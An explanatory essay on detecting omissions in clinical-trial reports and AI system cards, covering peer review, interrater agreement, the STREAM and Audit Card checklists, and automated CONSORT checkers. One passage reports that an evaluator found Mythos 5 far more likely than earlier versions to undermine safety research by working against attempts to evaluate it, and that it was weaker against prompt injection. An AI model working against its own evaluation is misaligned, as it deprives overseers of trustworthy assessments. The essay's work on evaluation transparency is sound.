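The simplest explanation is that nothing on the page draws attention to an omission. A reviewer who knows about trials may notice a biased method of assigning patients when the paper describes it. But to notice that a paper never mentions allocation concealment, the reviewer must already have thought to check for it.

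The results for allocation concealment fit this well. Ordinary reviewers found 8% of the omissions, while junior researchers with a list of questions found 82%. But the reviewers in the trials by Speich and colleagues also had a list, and it did not help. One difference is that COBPeer required the junior researchers to answer every question, whereas the reviewers in the other trials could read the email and then review the paper as usual. The form in IICARus had a similar weakness because nobody verified it.

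Reviewers also focus on whether the results are interesting and believable. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent out two versions of a trial report that were identical except that one reported a positive main finding and the other reported no difference between the treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the methods were the same.

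This is good evidence that how hard reviewers look depends on the result. But they might still have missed omissions if the result had been different, because a sceptical reader may still concentrate on what is in the paper. The comments collected by Hopewell and colleagues suggest that reviewers focused on analyses and conclusions. They asked for extra analyses in 20 manuscripts, the same number in which they mentioned CONSORT, and commented on the conclusions in 30.

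Third, everyone may assume somebody else has checked. The editor relies on the reviewers, a reviewer relies on the editor or the author's completed form, and no one compares the paper with the checklist. This is plausible, and Blanco and colleagues suspected it, but the evidence is thin because none of these studies asked reviewers what they thought others had done. Reviewers may also be unsure what their job involves. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review.

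Adding ordinary reviewers probably won't solve this. In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, an average of 2.5 reviewers together caught 20% of the incomplete CONSORT items. If they worked independently and were equally good, each caught only about 8%, and five would catch about 36%. When outside assessors are involved in evaluating an AI model, a reader might likewise wrongly assume that they checked the whole system card.

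Reviewers might first blame a lack of time. Reviewing is usually unpaid, and Speich and colleagues thought heavy workloads were a likely reason their reminders failed. At the *BMJ*, reviewers spent a little under two hours on each test paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Hopewell and colleagues needed 15 to 20 minutes to check a paper's methods against CONSORT items, so adding this check would lengthen a two-hour review by about a sixth.

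That figure is optimistic because these were specialists who only recorded what was missing. The statistician at *Medicina Clínica* took 28 minutes to read a paper and another 41 to write the comments. Still, the time needed is short compared with the months a paper spends in review. Hopewell and colleagues suggested giving the task to a trained editorial assistant before the paper goes to outside reviewers.

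### How far trained readers agree

Someone who applies a checklist carefully will still disagree with other careful readers about some items. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two readers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers to which the readers gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reader had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By convention, values of 0.61 or higher count as "substantial" agreement.

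A 2001 *JAMA* study by Moher, Jones and Lepage compared trial reports from before and after CONSORT was introduced. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) reports that two trained readers in that study agreed completely on explicit items, such as the criteria for including patients, but that their agreement (kappa) was only 0.53 for allocation concealment and 0.54 for deviations from the protocol.

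A kappa should be reported with the percentage of agreement, because nearly equal kappas can come from very different amounts of disagreement. Suppose two readers label 100 papers for allocation concealment, and each marks half of them as adequate. They would agree on 50 by chance, so a kappa of 0.53 means that they disagree on 23 or 24. If nearly all the papers get the same label, with each reader marking 93 as adequate, a kappa of about 0.54 means that they disagree on only six.

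Much of this disagreement is about how much detail is enough. Chauvin and colleagues asked their systematic reviewers to recheck 372 items that they had passed but a junior researcher or an ordinary reviewer had flagged. The systematic reviewers changed their minds about eight. People may be reluctant to reverse their own decisions, but so few changes suggest that careless mistakes were rare and that the two sides applied different standards.

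Readers agree more when they know exactly what to look for. In the *BMJ* experiment, two researchers counted how many of the planted errors each review mentioned. The intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) between their counts was 0.91. It was 0.65 when two editors rated the general quality of the same reviews. The three statisticians at *Medicina Clínica*, who judged the quality of whole papers, reached only 0.46 before they discussed their scores.

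These figures limit how much agreement anyone can reasonably demand of a checker, human or software. If two trained readers disagree on 23 of 100 papers, a checker as good as either of them will also disagree with one reader's labels on about 23. The test is fairer if two readers discuss their differences and settle on one set of labels, but another pair might settle the borderline cases differently. It is reasonable to expect near-perfect agreement on a registration number. For allocation concealment, whoever tests the checker should first have two people label the same papers independently, then compare how often the checker agrees with them to how often they agree with each other.

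## Scoring a system card by hand

Two people can grade a system card much as researchers grade a trial report. They choose a checklist, list the tests the card describes, and mark each item for each test as met, partly met, unmet or not applicable, with a quotation to support the mark. They then settle their disagreements and show the result to the developer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied this procedure to three cards from spring 2025. All three had large gaps, and one gap probably made a new model look no better at virology than its predecessor.

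### Choosing a checklist

STREAM suits readers checking whether a developer has described a particular test well enough for outsiders to interpret the score. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues built STREAM on an earlier checklist by team member Luca Righetti and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

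| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, how the answer key was made and checked, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing time used to get the model's best performance |
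| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

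A developer could satisfy a loosely worded checklist with an uninformative sentence, so McCaslin and colleagues made the criteria specific. For example, they ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer wrote the test. They also wanted to keep the extra work small, and when they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

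STREAM covers much less about who ran a test and on what terms, which matters most when a developer relies on an outside evaluator. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for such cases, based on 25 earlier works about evaluating AI. Evaluators should report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. They should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All this can go in a section of the system card instead of a separate document.

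The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores companies. Its indicators cover subjects well outside safety testing, such as training data and computing power. A company can therefore score poorly on the Index and still publish a thorough account of its biology tests.

Governments have begun to publish advice too. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the uses it should inform, and document their metrics, data and procedures. These recommendations are sensible but hard to grade with, because they are so general that two readers could easily disagree about whether a card follows them.

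### Listing the tests

Under STREAM, the grader scores each test separately and so must first list them, which takes judgement. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic divides its chemical and biological evaluations into those run by people and those run automatically, then divides the automated ones by whether they concern known or novel weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote version 1 of STREAM for benchmarks only, so it covers automated benchmarks like these but not uplift trials or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

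More biology tests appear about 180 pages later, among the tests of general capabilities. They cover protein design, organic chemistry and laboratory protocols. Some of these skills might help an attacker, so a grader could argue for including these tests. A reasonable rule is to grade only the tests that the developer relies on for its conclusion about risk, and to write down which ones this excludes. Otherwise two graders may score the same card differently because they started from different lists of tests.

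Under STREAM, only what appears in the system card counts. If a developer uses a published benchmark but leaves out the human scores, it gets no credit for them, even though readers could find them in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to find the evidence in one place. This rule penalizes Anthropic, which publishes separate Risk Reports. One solution is to give two scores, one for the card alone and one for the card and the Risk Report together.

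### Marking each criterion

Each criterion in STREAM has a minimum standard and a standard for full credit. A description that meets only the minimum earns half a point, and one that also includes the details required for full credit earns a whole point.

Criterion 1(iii), for example, requires the developer to print, at a minimum, one question from the test with an answer. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. The developer can black out dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues omit the pathogen's name and about a thousand words of laboratory procedure from their model answer, but a reader can still see that the question requires a detailed, multi-step protocol.

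To meet criterion 1(ii) at a minimum, the developer must say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, justify it briefly and say whether it chose the range before running the test. In the model answer, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting in the laboratory. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence for it, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have this asymmetry, and readers can't infer it from the score.

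No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some of them are alternatives. Three apply only if people graded the answers and another three only if an AI model did. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key needs neither. If there is also no human comparison, the three criteria about one drop out as well, which leaves

$$28 - 3 - 3 - 3 = 19$$

applicable criteria. Reed and colleagues used this number for two of the tests in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two criteria on *why* there is no human comparison still apply, so a developer can't raise its score by leaving one out.

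Some details could help an attacker, and others are commercially valuable. STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive details if the card states that they were shared with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides an attestation. A sentence such as "we omit details for security reasons" is not enough alone. The grader should check that the attestation covers each missing detail, since an institute may have seen the questions but not the prompts.

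The grader should copy out the passage that supports each mark. When a criterion is unmet, there is no passage to copy, so it helps to record which sections the grader checked and which search terms they used. A second reader can then look elsewhere.

### Two recent cards as examples

OpenAI's card for its GPT-6.2 models describes a biology test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Stephen Turner (2026) quotes the description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The table applies five STREAM criteria to that description. The marks are illustrative and do not come from any published scoring.

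| Criterion | What OpenAI's description contains | Mark for this passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1(i) Capability and threat | The capability, but no type of attacker or form of misuse | Not satisfied |
| 1(ii) What a score can show | The word "exploratory" | Disputed |
| 1(iii) Sample question | None | Not satisfied |
| 2(i) Number of questions | 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics | Satisfied, if each result gives one question |
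| 2(ii) Format and scoring | The model estimates a probability, but there is no scoring rule | Partially satisfied at most |

These marks are provisional, because a grader would have to search all 16 pages of the card that describe OpenAI's biological evaluations (pages 7 to 22) before confirming a gap. STREAM allows a developer to describe a threat once for the whole card, as long as a reader can reasonably tell which tests it applies to.

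The word "exploratory" is the hardest to score. If a test is not central to the safety assessment, a developer can earn full credit on criterion 1(ii) by saying so. Two readers could differ by a full point on whether "exploratory" is enough. One might accept it, while the other might object that OpenAI could run an exploratory test and still give the result some weight.

The number of questions is also unclear. OpenAI collected 21 results, but the model receives a hypothesis in each trial, and the researchers may have tested several hypotheses in one experiment. The number affects how much a reader can trust the score, since a test with 21 questions can't reliably distinguish two similar models.

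The conclusions in a card also need marking. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model falls short on novel weapons. As evidence, it reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. This conclusion is clear and tied to evidence, so it should earn at least partial credit on criterion 6(i).

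Criterion 6(ii) is harder to meet. The developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance. Anthropic's reference to disqualifying weaknesses is a start, because it implies that a model without them might have received the more serious rating. A grader would next check whether Anthropic names those weaknesses and states how many the model would have had to overcome. If Anthropic described them only in the Mythos 5.1 card, that description would earn no credit here under STREAM's single-document rule.

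### The second reader and the developer

McCaslin and colleagues tried to write criteria that independent readers would mostly agree on. Before finishing STREAM, they had five people use a draft to score two cards, then clarified the wording where needed. Reed and colleagues still found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable.

Two of the three reviewers independently marked each test in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards and wrote a short reason for every mark. All three then met to discuss the differences, and voted in the few cases where they could not agree. Because time was short, only one reviewer made the initial assessment of Google DeepMind's card, though all three reviewed it together afterwards. They did not report how often the first two reviewers had agreed, so it's hard to know how much another team's scores would differ. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they probably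 shared an understanding of each criterion that an outsider with only the written rubric would lack.

Reed and colleagues then sent each company's safety team a summary of the marks and the reasons for them, and considered any objections before settling the final scores. Catching mistakes this way takes little effort, because the people who wrote a long card know where everything is. It also lets the developer supply missing information privately, so the grader should raise a mark only if the developer can point to a passage already in the card. A later edition that adds the information can be scored separately.

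### What three developers reported in spring 2025

The three cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic at least partially satisfied 11 of 23 on its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind no more than 5 of 19 on any test.

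These counts are generous because they treat partially satisfied criteria the same as fully satisfied ones. Under STREAM's points system, OpenAI's 11 out of 20 could come to anywhere from 5.5 points (28%), if it satisfied all eleven criteria only partially, to 11 points (55%), if it satisfied them all fully.

Reed and colleagues also identified the best mark any card earned on each criterion. The best mark was full credit on 8 of the 23 criteria and partial credit on another 8. (The total is 23 rather than 28 apparently because they counted alternatives, such as human and automated grading, only once.) Developers could improve a lot by copying each other, but a card that matched the best example on every criterion would still have earned only 12 points out of 23, or 52%.

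No developer met the other seven criteria on any test. Three of these were particularly important: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. (The paper numbers the criterion on sample questions in three different ways. It is 1(iii) in STREAM's checklist.)

The lack of sample questions mattered most when outsiders could not see the test. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. A reader could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which are very different abilities, or whether a short summary would count as a correct answer. One redacted question would have made this much clearer. Publishing a single example carries little risk of spoiling the test, though developers may worry that a published question will end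 up in training data.

Elicitation is harder to fix because the details may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. But without them, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or because the developer gave it poor instructions or too little time. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers share the full details with a third party, who could publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

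Some other omissions had no obvious excuse. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers of the Gemini card could see that it had improved but not that it was performing at about expert level. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts to the chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison needs care because, as Reed and colleagues acknowledged, the experts had answered in a harder format than Gemini had.

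A quicker reading of the same cards gave a similar ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of that nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, rated Anthropic's level of detail on chemical and biological tests as high and Google DeepMind's as moderate. It also listed a human comparison, in brackets, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Reed and colleagues found none on the benchmarks. Disagreements like this are much easier to resolve when a grader records the passage supporting each mark.

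The sample is weak evidence about AI developers in general. Reed and colleagues chose cards with enough detail to compare, which excluded companies that published no card or almost nothing on chemical and biological tests. The three cards also came out before STREAM, so the scores reflect what developers reported without it.

There is very little public evidence of what has happened since. Staff at AI companies commented on drafts of STREAM, but it's hard to find a developer that has said its cards follow the checklist. Nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of the 2026 cards. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The length of recent cards fits this, but a longer card may just describe more tests, each with the same gaps.

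### A virology test in two formats

Disclosing a fact isn't always enough to make it useful. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that both o3 and its older model o1 scored 59% on the virology test. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a format in which the model chooses a single correct answer.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio later tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

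A simple model shows how the harder format can reveal a difference. Suppose each question has five statements, and the model must judge all of them correctly to get the point. If it has the same independent chance $p$ of judging each statement correctly, its expected score is $p^5$. Then

$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.81^5 \approx 0.35$$

so a rise from 81% to 85% on individual statements would be enough to produce the nine-point gap. In the single-answer format, a model can often find one answer it is sure of and ignore the rest, so a small improvement of this kind may not show. The same arithmetic is a warning against reading too much into the nine points, because the harder format magnifies small differences.

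Reed and colleagues suggested that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is plausible, though 59% is strangely low for a saturated test. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may have prompted the models differently. Even so, the format is the most likely reason that the gain did not appear in OpenAI's results.

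SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have warned readers that it was departing from it. But OpenAI could have pointed out that choosing one answer is easier and might hide an improvement. It did something like this for ProtocolQA, where it clearly explained that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A grader who only checks whether the card states the format would mark the virology test as fully reported. Under criterion 2(ii), it would be better to check whether a reader could tell how the format affects the score.

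### Who ran the test, and on what terms

Staufer and colleagues applied their own checklist to 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. As with STREAM, they graded only the reporting, so an evaluator who said that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, could earn full marks for review.

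The average score was 0.86 out of 2. The reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored much lower on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on integrity, and none scored above 1. Twelve included some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

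Scores could vary widely between reports from a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so a company's reputation for openness is a poor substitute for reading the card itself. One weakness of the survey, as of the STREAM scoring, is that the same people designed the checklist, chose the reports and scored them. The three-point scale is also coarse, because a 1 can cover anything from a passing mention to a fairly good paragraph.

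The access and integrity scores are the most worrying, because readers need this information to judge outside testing. A finding of no dangerous behaviour is much stronger evidence if the evaluator had several weeks with a version without safeguards than if it had two days with the public product. Readers also need to know about payment, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

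METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how little space these disclosures take. Besides the ten days of access and Anthropic's chance to edit the summary, METR disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that it tested the model through an API, the interface programmers use. It also made clear that it was asking both whether AI had already dramatically sped up research at Anthropic during the model's development and whether Opus 5.5 would do so now.

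On the scale used by Staufer and colleagues, this would earn at least 1 for integrity and 1 for access, and probably 2 for what METR tested. These marks are again only an illustration. A grader would then check whether the report explains how METR was chosen and whether the model it tested had its safeguards switched on. All three of METR's own reports in the 2025 survey scored 0 for integrity, so METR now discloses more about its terms than it did then. The improvement took only a few sentences, though one evaluator can't show that the field has changed.

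### Company scores and changes between cards

A company's overall transparency score is not a score for any particular card, though people often cite it as one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and solid tests of whether its models can do AI research or scheme against their developers. It also criticizes the frameworks of five leading companies for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. Most of these points concern a company's policies and the quality of its tests, so a grader would still need to read the card to find out whether it describes the tests properly.

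Trends in company scores are also easy to misread. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the indicators changed between the two editions. Some or all of the fall could have come from harder questions rather than from companies disclosing less, and it's impossible to tell how much from the two averages alone. A fair comparison would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

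Comparing successive cards from one developer avoids some of this trouble. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. A grader who read only the new card could easily miss this change. Even so, Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than the other two companies.

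Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public could not use. It found similar practices across the industry. Reproducibility is a different standard from STREAM's, since a developer can describe a private test in enough detail for readers to interpret the score, even if nobody else can run it.

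Simula's most serious complaint was that Anthropic had reported setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", which it called the clearest sign that the company had presented the model too favourably. In tests that Anthropic reported in the card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour, though the absolute rate may still be low. The safeguards were also less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks.

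Whether a headline is too reassuring is a matter of opinion. Anthropic did publish the results, and a checklist would give it credit for them wherever they appeared in the card. But many people read only the summary of a document this long, so a grader should also record whether each important bad result appears there. This takes a few extra minutes, because the grader has already found the relevant passages during marking.

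## How well automated checkers find omissions in trial reports

An automated checker is software that reads a document and labels each checklist item as reported or missing. In tests on trial reports, checkers have been good at recognising reported items. Their accuracy in finding omissions has ranged from very poor to very good, even when two research teams used the same AI model. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers asked the question and what they counted as an omission.

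### How a checker works

Older checkers classify each sentence of a paper by the checklist items it addresses. To build one, researchers label the sentences in a set of papers by item, then train a program to do the same with new papers. One widely used set, CONSORT-TM, consists of 50 trial reports with 10,709 sentences, labelled for the 37 parts of the 2010 CONSORT checklist. In *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications* (2024), Jiang, Lan and colleagues used CONSORT-TM to train PubMedBERT, a small language model built for medical text. The model receives each sentence along with the neighbouring sentences and the section headings, and predicts which items the sentence addresses. If no sentence matches an item, the checker marks the item as missing.

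The method works well for common items, such as the criteria for including patients, and badly for rare ones, such as allocation concealment. It is also better at detecting that a topic is mentioned than at detecting whether enough detail is given. In one paper, the authors wrote only that they had taken their sample size calculation from an earlier study. PubMedBERT classified the item as reported, although the sentence gave no details of the calculation.

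Large language models such as GPT-5 don't need this training. A researcher converts the paper to text, which may lose the tables and figures, and sends it to the model with the checklist's wording and a list of permitted labels. The model returns labels in a fixed format so that a program can count them. The researcher can ask about the whole checklist at once, or about one item at a time, sending the paper again with each question. Some researchers also ask for a quotation or short explanation with each label so that a person can check it.

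### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score a checker by its precision and recall for a particular label. For the label "missing", these are flag precision (how many of the flags are right) and omission recall (how many of the omissions the checker finds). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

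F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A checker that flags only one omission, correctly, has perfect precision but almost no recall, so its F1 is close to zero.

Each label has its own F1 score, and the one for "reported" is a poor measure of how well a checker finds omissions. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is even more misleading. Authors report most items, so a checker can have high accuracy without finding any omissions. *RAPID*, for example, describes a checklist generator with an accuracy of 92.11% on CONSORT, but this figure alone doesn't show how many omissions it would catch.

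### Sixteen models and 847 omissions

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models. Ten people trained in epidemiology or statistics labelled 150 trial reports from 2020 to 2025. Two of them checked each report against the 37 parts of the checklist, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Of the 5,550 reference labels, 3,868 were "reported", 847 were "missing" and 835 were "not applicable".

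The 16 models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, three DeepSeek models, three Qwen models, two Llama 4 models and Mistral Small 3.1. The best of them had an F1 above 0.85 for reported items. For omissions, GPT-5 mini had the highest F1, at 0.385, and GPT-4o had only 0.166.

The high scores for reported items are less impressive than they look. A program that answered "reported" every time, without opening a paper, would be right on

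$$\frac{3{,}868}{5{,}550} = 69.7\%$$

of the items and would find none of the omissions. Its F1 for reported items would be 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models, had an accuracy of 80.6% and an F1 of 0.887.

He et al. reported only the F1 for omissions, 0.385, which different combinations of precision and recall could produce. If both were 0.385, GPT-5 mini would have found about 326 of the 847 omissions and raised 521 false flags. A more cautious checker could get the same F1 by finding a quarter of the omissions with a precision of about 84%. An editor might find only the second checker useful, because the first would raise so many false flags.

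Another simple program would do better than any of the 16 models. Three items accounted for many of the omissions: who carried out the randomisation (missing in 87.3% of papers), allocation concealment (62.0%) and the dates of recruitment (56.0%). A program that flagged only these three items in every paper would raise 450 flags, 308 of them correct, and its F1 for omissions would be 0.47. This comparison is a little unfair because it relies on knowing the results in advance, but researchers already knew that authors often leave out allocation concealment.

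Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The main result is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.634. F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which averaged 0.699 and 0.496 across the labels for this model, so its score should have been at most about 0.60. Its agreement with the experts (a kappa of 0.280) is also lower than is possible with an accuracy of 80.6%, given how common each label was. He and colleagues must have calculated some of these numbers differently from how they described. The scores for single labels may have the same problem, so it's safer to read 0.385 as "poor" than as an exact measurement.

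### "Not reported" and "not applicable"

The most common error was to call an unreported item "not applicable". Under CONSORT, authors should describe important changes to the methods after a trial began. When a paper said nothing about changes, the models often answered that the item did not apply because the article mentioned none. He and colleagues counted this as wrong because they considered saying nothing to be an omission. The models made the same error with interim analyses (looking at the results before the trial is over) and with the reasons a trial ended.

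This error inflates a paper's compliance score, because the score excludes items marked "not applicable". If a paper omits ten applicable items and the checker marks five of them "not applicable", only the other five lower its score.

However, a person with only the models' instructions might well have made the same mistake. The instructions defined "not applicable" with a single example, blinding in a trial that had none, and did not explain how to treat events that may never have happened. The checklist asks for interim analyses "when applicable".

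The experts don't seem to have followed the rule consistently either. Very few papers describe changes to their methods, so this item should have been among the most frequently missing if the experts had always counted the lack of any mention as an omission. Yet no item outside the three above was missing in more than 56% of the papers. The experts probably labelled many papers that mentioned no changes "not applicable", as the models did.

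A second error was more clearly the models' fault. The evidence they quoted for allocation concealment was often a description of how the researchers had generated the random list, which is a separate precaution.

### Asking about one item at a time

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion with older models in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-7B-chat on the 50 papers in CONSORT-TM. For each item, the model received the whole paper and one question. It had to explain its reasoning, then answer "met" or "not met", then rate its confidence. It could not answer "not applicable".

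The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini for further work because it was nearly as good as GPT-4 and more efficient. Its accuracy was 0.81. For items labelled "met", its precision was 0.97 and its recall was 0.77, so its F1 of 0.86 measures how well it identified reported items. The main results do not give the share of omissions it caught or the share of its flags that were correct, but readers can calculate both from the accuracy, precision and recall.

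Let $r$ be the share of items that the papers really reported. The checker wrongly flagged 23% of these as missing. Since 3% of its "met" answers were wrong, it also passed a number of missing items equal to about $0.024r$. These two kinds of error add up to the 19% of answers that were wrong:

$$0.23r + 0.024r = 0.19 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.75$$

For every 1,000 items, the papers reported about 749 and left out 251. The checker wrongly marked 18 of the missing items as reported and flagged the other 233, for an omission recall of about 93%. It also flagged 172 items that the papers had reported, so only about 58% of its flags were right. These percentages could be off by a few points because the calculation starts from rounded numbers. However, people found an average of 27.5 of the 37 items in these papers, or 74%, which supports the estimate of about 75% for $r$.

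GPT-4o-mini did about as well as the junior researchers in the study by Chauvin and colleagues, who found 86% of omissions with the help of a questionnaire. The published rates imply that about 60% of the items they flagged as missing were missing. GPT-4o-mini was tested on different papers and items, so the comparison doesn't show that it would do better than the junior researchers.

Srinivasan and colleagues also claimed that all four models beat the previous best system by at least 40 percentage points. Their own results show leads of 23 to 38 points over an F1 of 0.51. That earlier score came from GPT-4 on a harder task, picking out the individual sentences that address an item. On the easier task of deciding whether a paper reports an item at all, PubMedBERT had already reached 0.92 on the same 50 papers, higher than any of the four newer results. (It had the advantage of training on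 other papers from the set.)

### Four excluded items and a confidence filter

The researchers next ran GPT-4o-mini on 21,041 trial reports and checked its assessments of 70. Four reviewers, three of them data scientists, judged 81.2% of these assessments correct, 10.4% partly correct and 8.3% incorrect. Srinivasan and colleagues cite 91.7% agreement with experts, which counts the partly correct assessments as agreement. The reviewers saw the model's answers before giving their own, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

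GPT-4o-mini did poorly on four items about events that don't happen in every trial: changes to the methods, changes to the outcomes, interim analyses and the reasons a trial ended. When a paper didn't mention such an event, the model answered "not met", but the reviewers thought the item did not apply. The experts in the study by He and colleagues, by contrast, were supposed to treat the missing information as an omission. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped the four items from their analysis and acknowledged this probably made the model look somewhat better than it was.

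These four items may also have inflated the derived omission recall of 93%. Fewer than 5% of the 21,041 papers reported any of them. If the 50 test papers were similar, these items accounted for nearly four of the nine or ten omissions in an average paper, and the model could get them right by answering "not met" when a paper didn't mention them.

The second precaution was to keep only the model's high-confidence answers, about 91% of the total. On the labelled papers, high-confidence answers were 92% accurate, and medium-confidence ones were much less accurate. This filter works well for studying thousands of papers, because a few missing answers have little effect on an average. It helps an editor less, because somebody still has to decide about the items it removes. The model must have given high-confidence answers less often on the labelled papers than on the rest. If 91% of its answers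 there had been 92% accurate, its overall accuracy on those papers would have been at least 84%, not 81%.

### What the 21,041 papers showed

By this measure, average compliance rose from 27.3% in papers from 1966 to 1990 to 33.9% in the 1990s, about 45% in the 2000s and 57.0% from 2010 to 2024. Compliance ranged from 35% in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology. Nearly all the papers (95.9%) explained the scientific background, but only 16.1% described how the researchers concealed the allocation, and 2.2% gave the location of the protocol.

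The rise is probably real, but the levels are probably too low. A checker that flags 23% of reported items as missing will underestimate compliance. If it made errors at the same rates on the large collection as on the 50 labelled papers, true compliance $c$ after 2010 would satisfy

$$0.77c + 0.07(1-c) = 0.57$$

which gives about 71%. The same correction moves the earliest figure only from 27% to 29%. The confidence filter and the dropped items must have changed the error rates, so 71% is only an illustration, but an error of this kind would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

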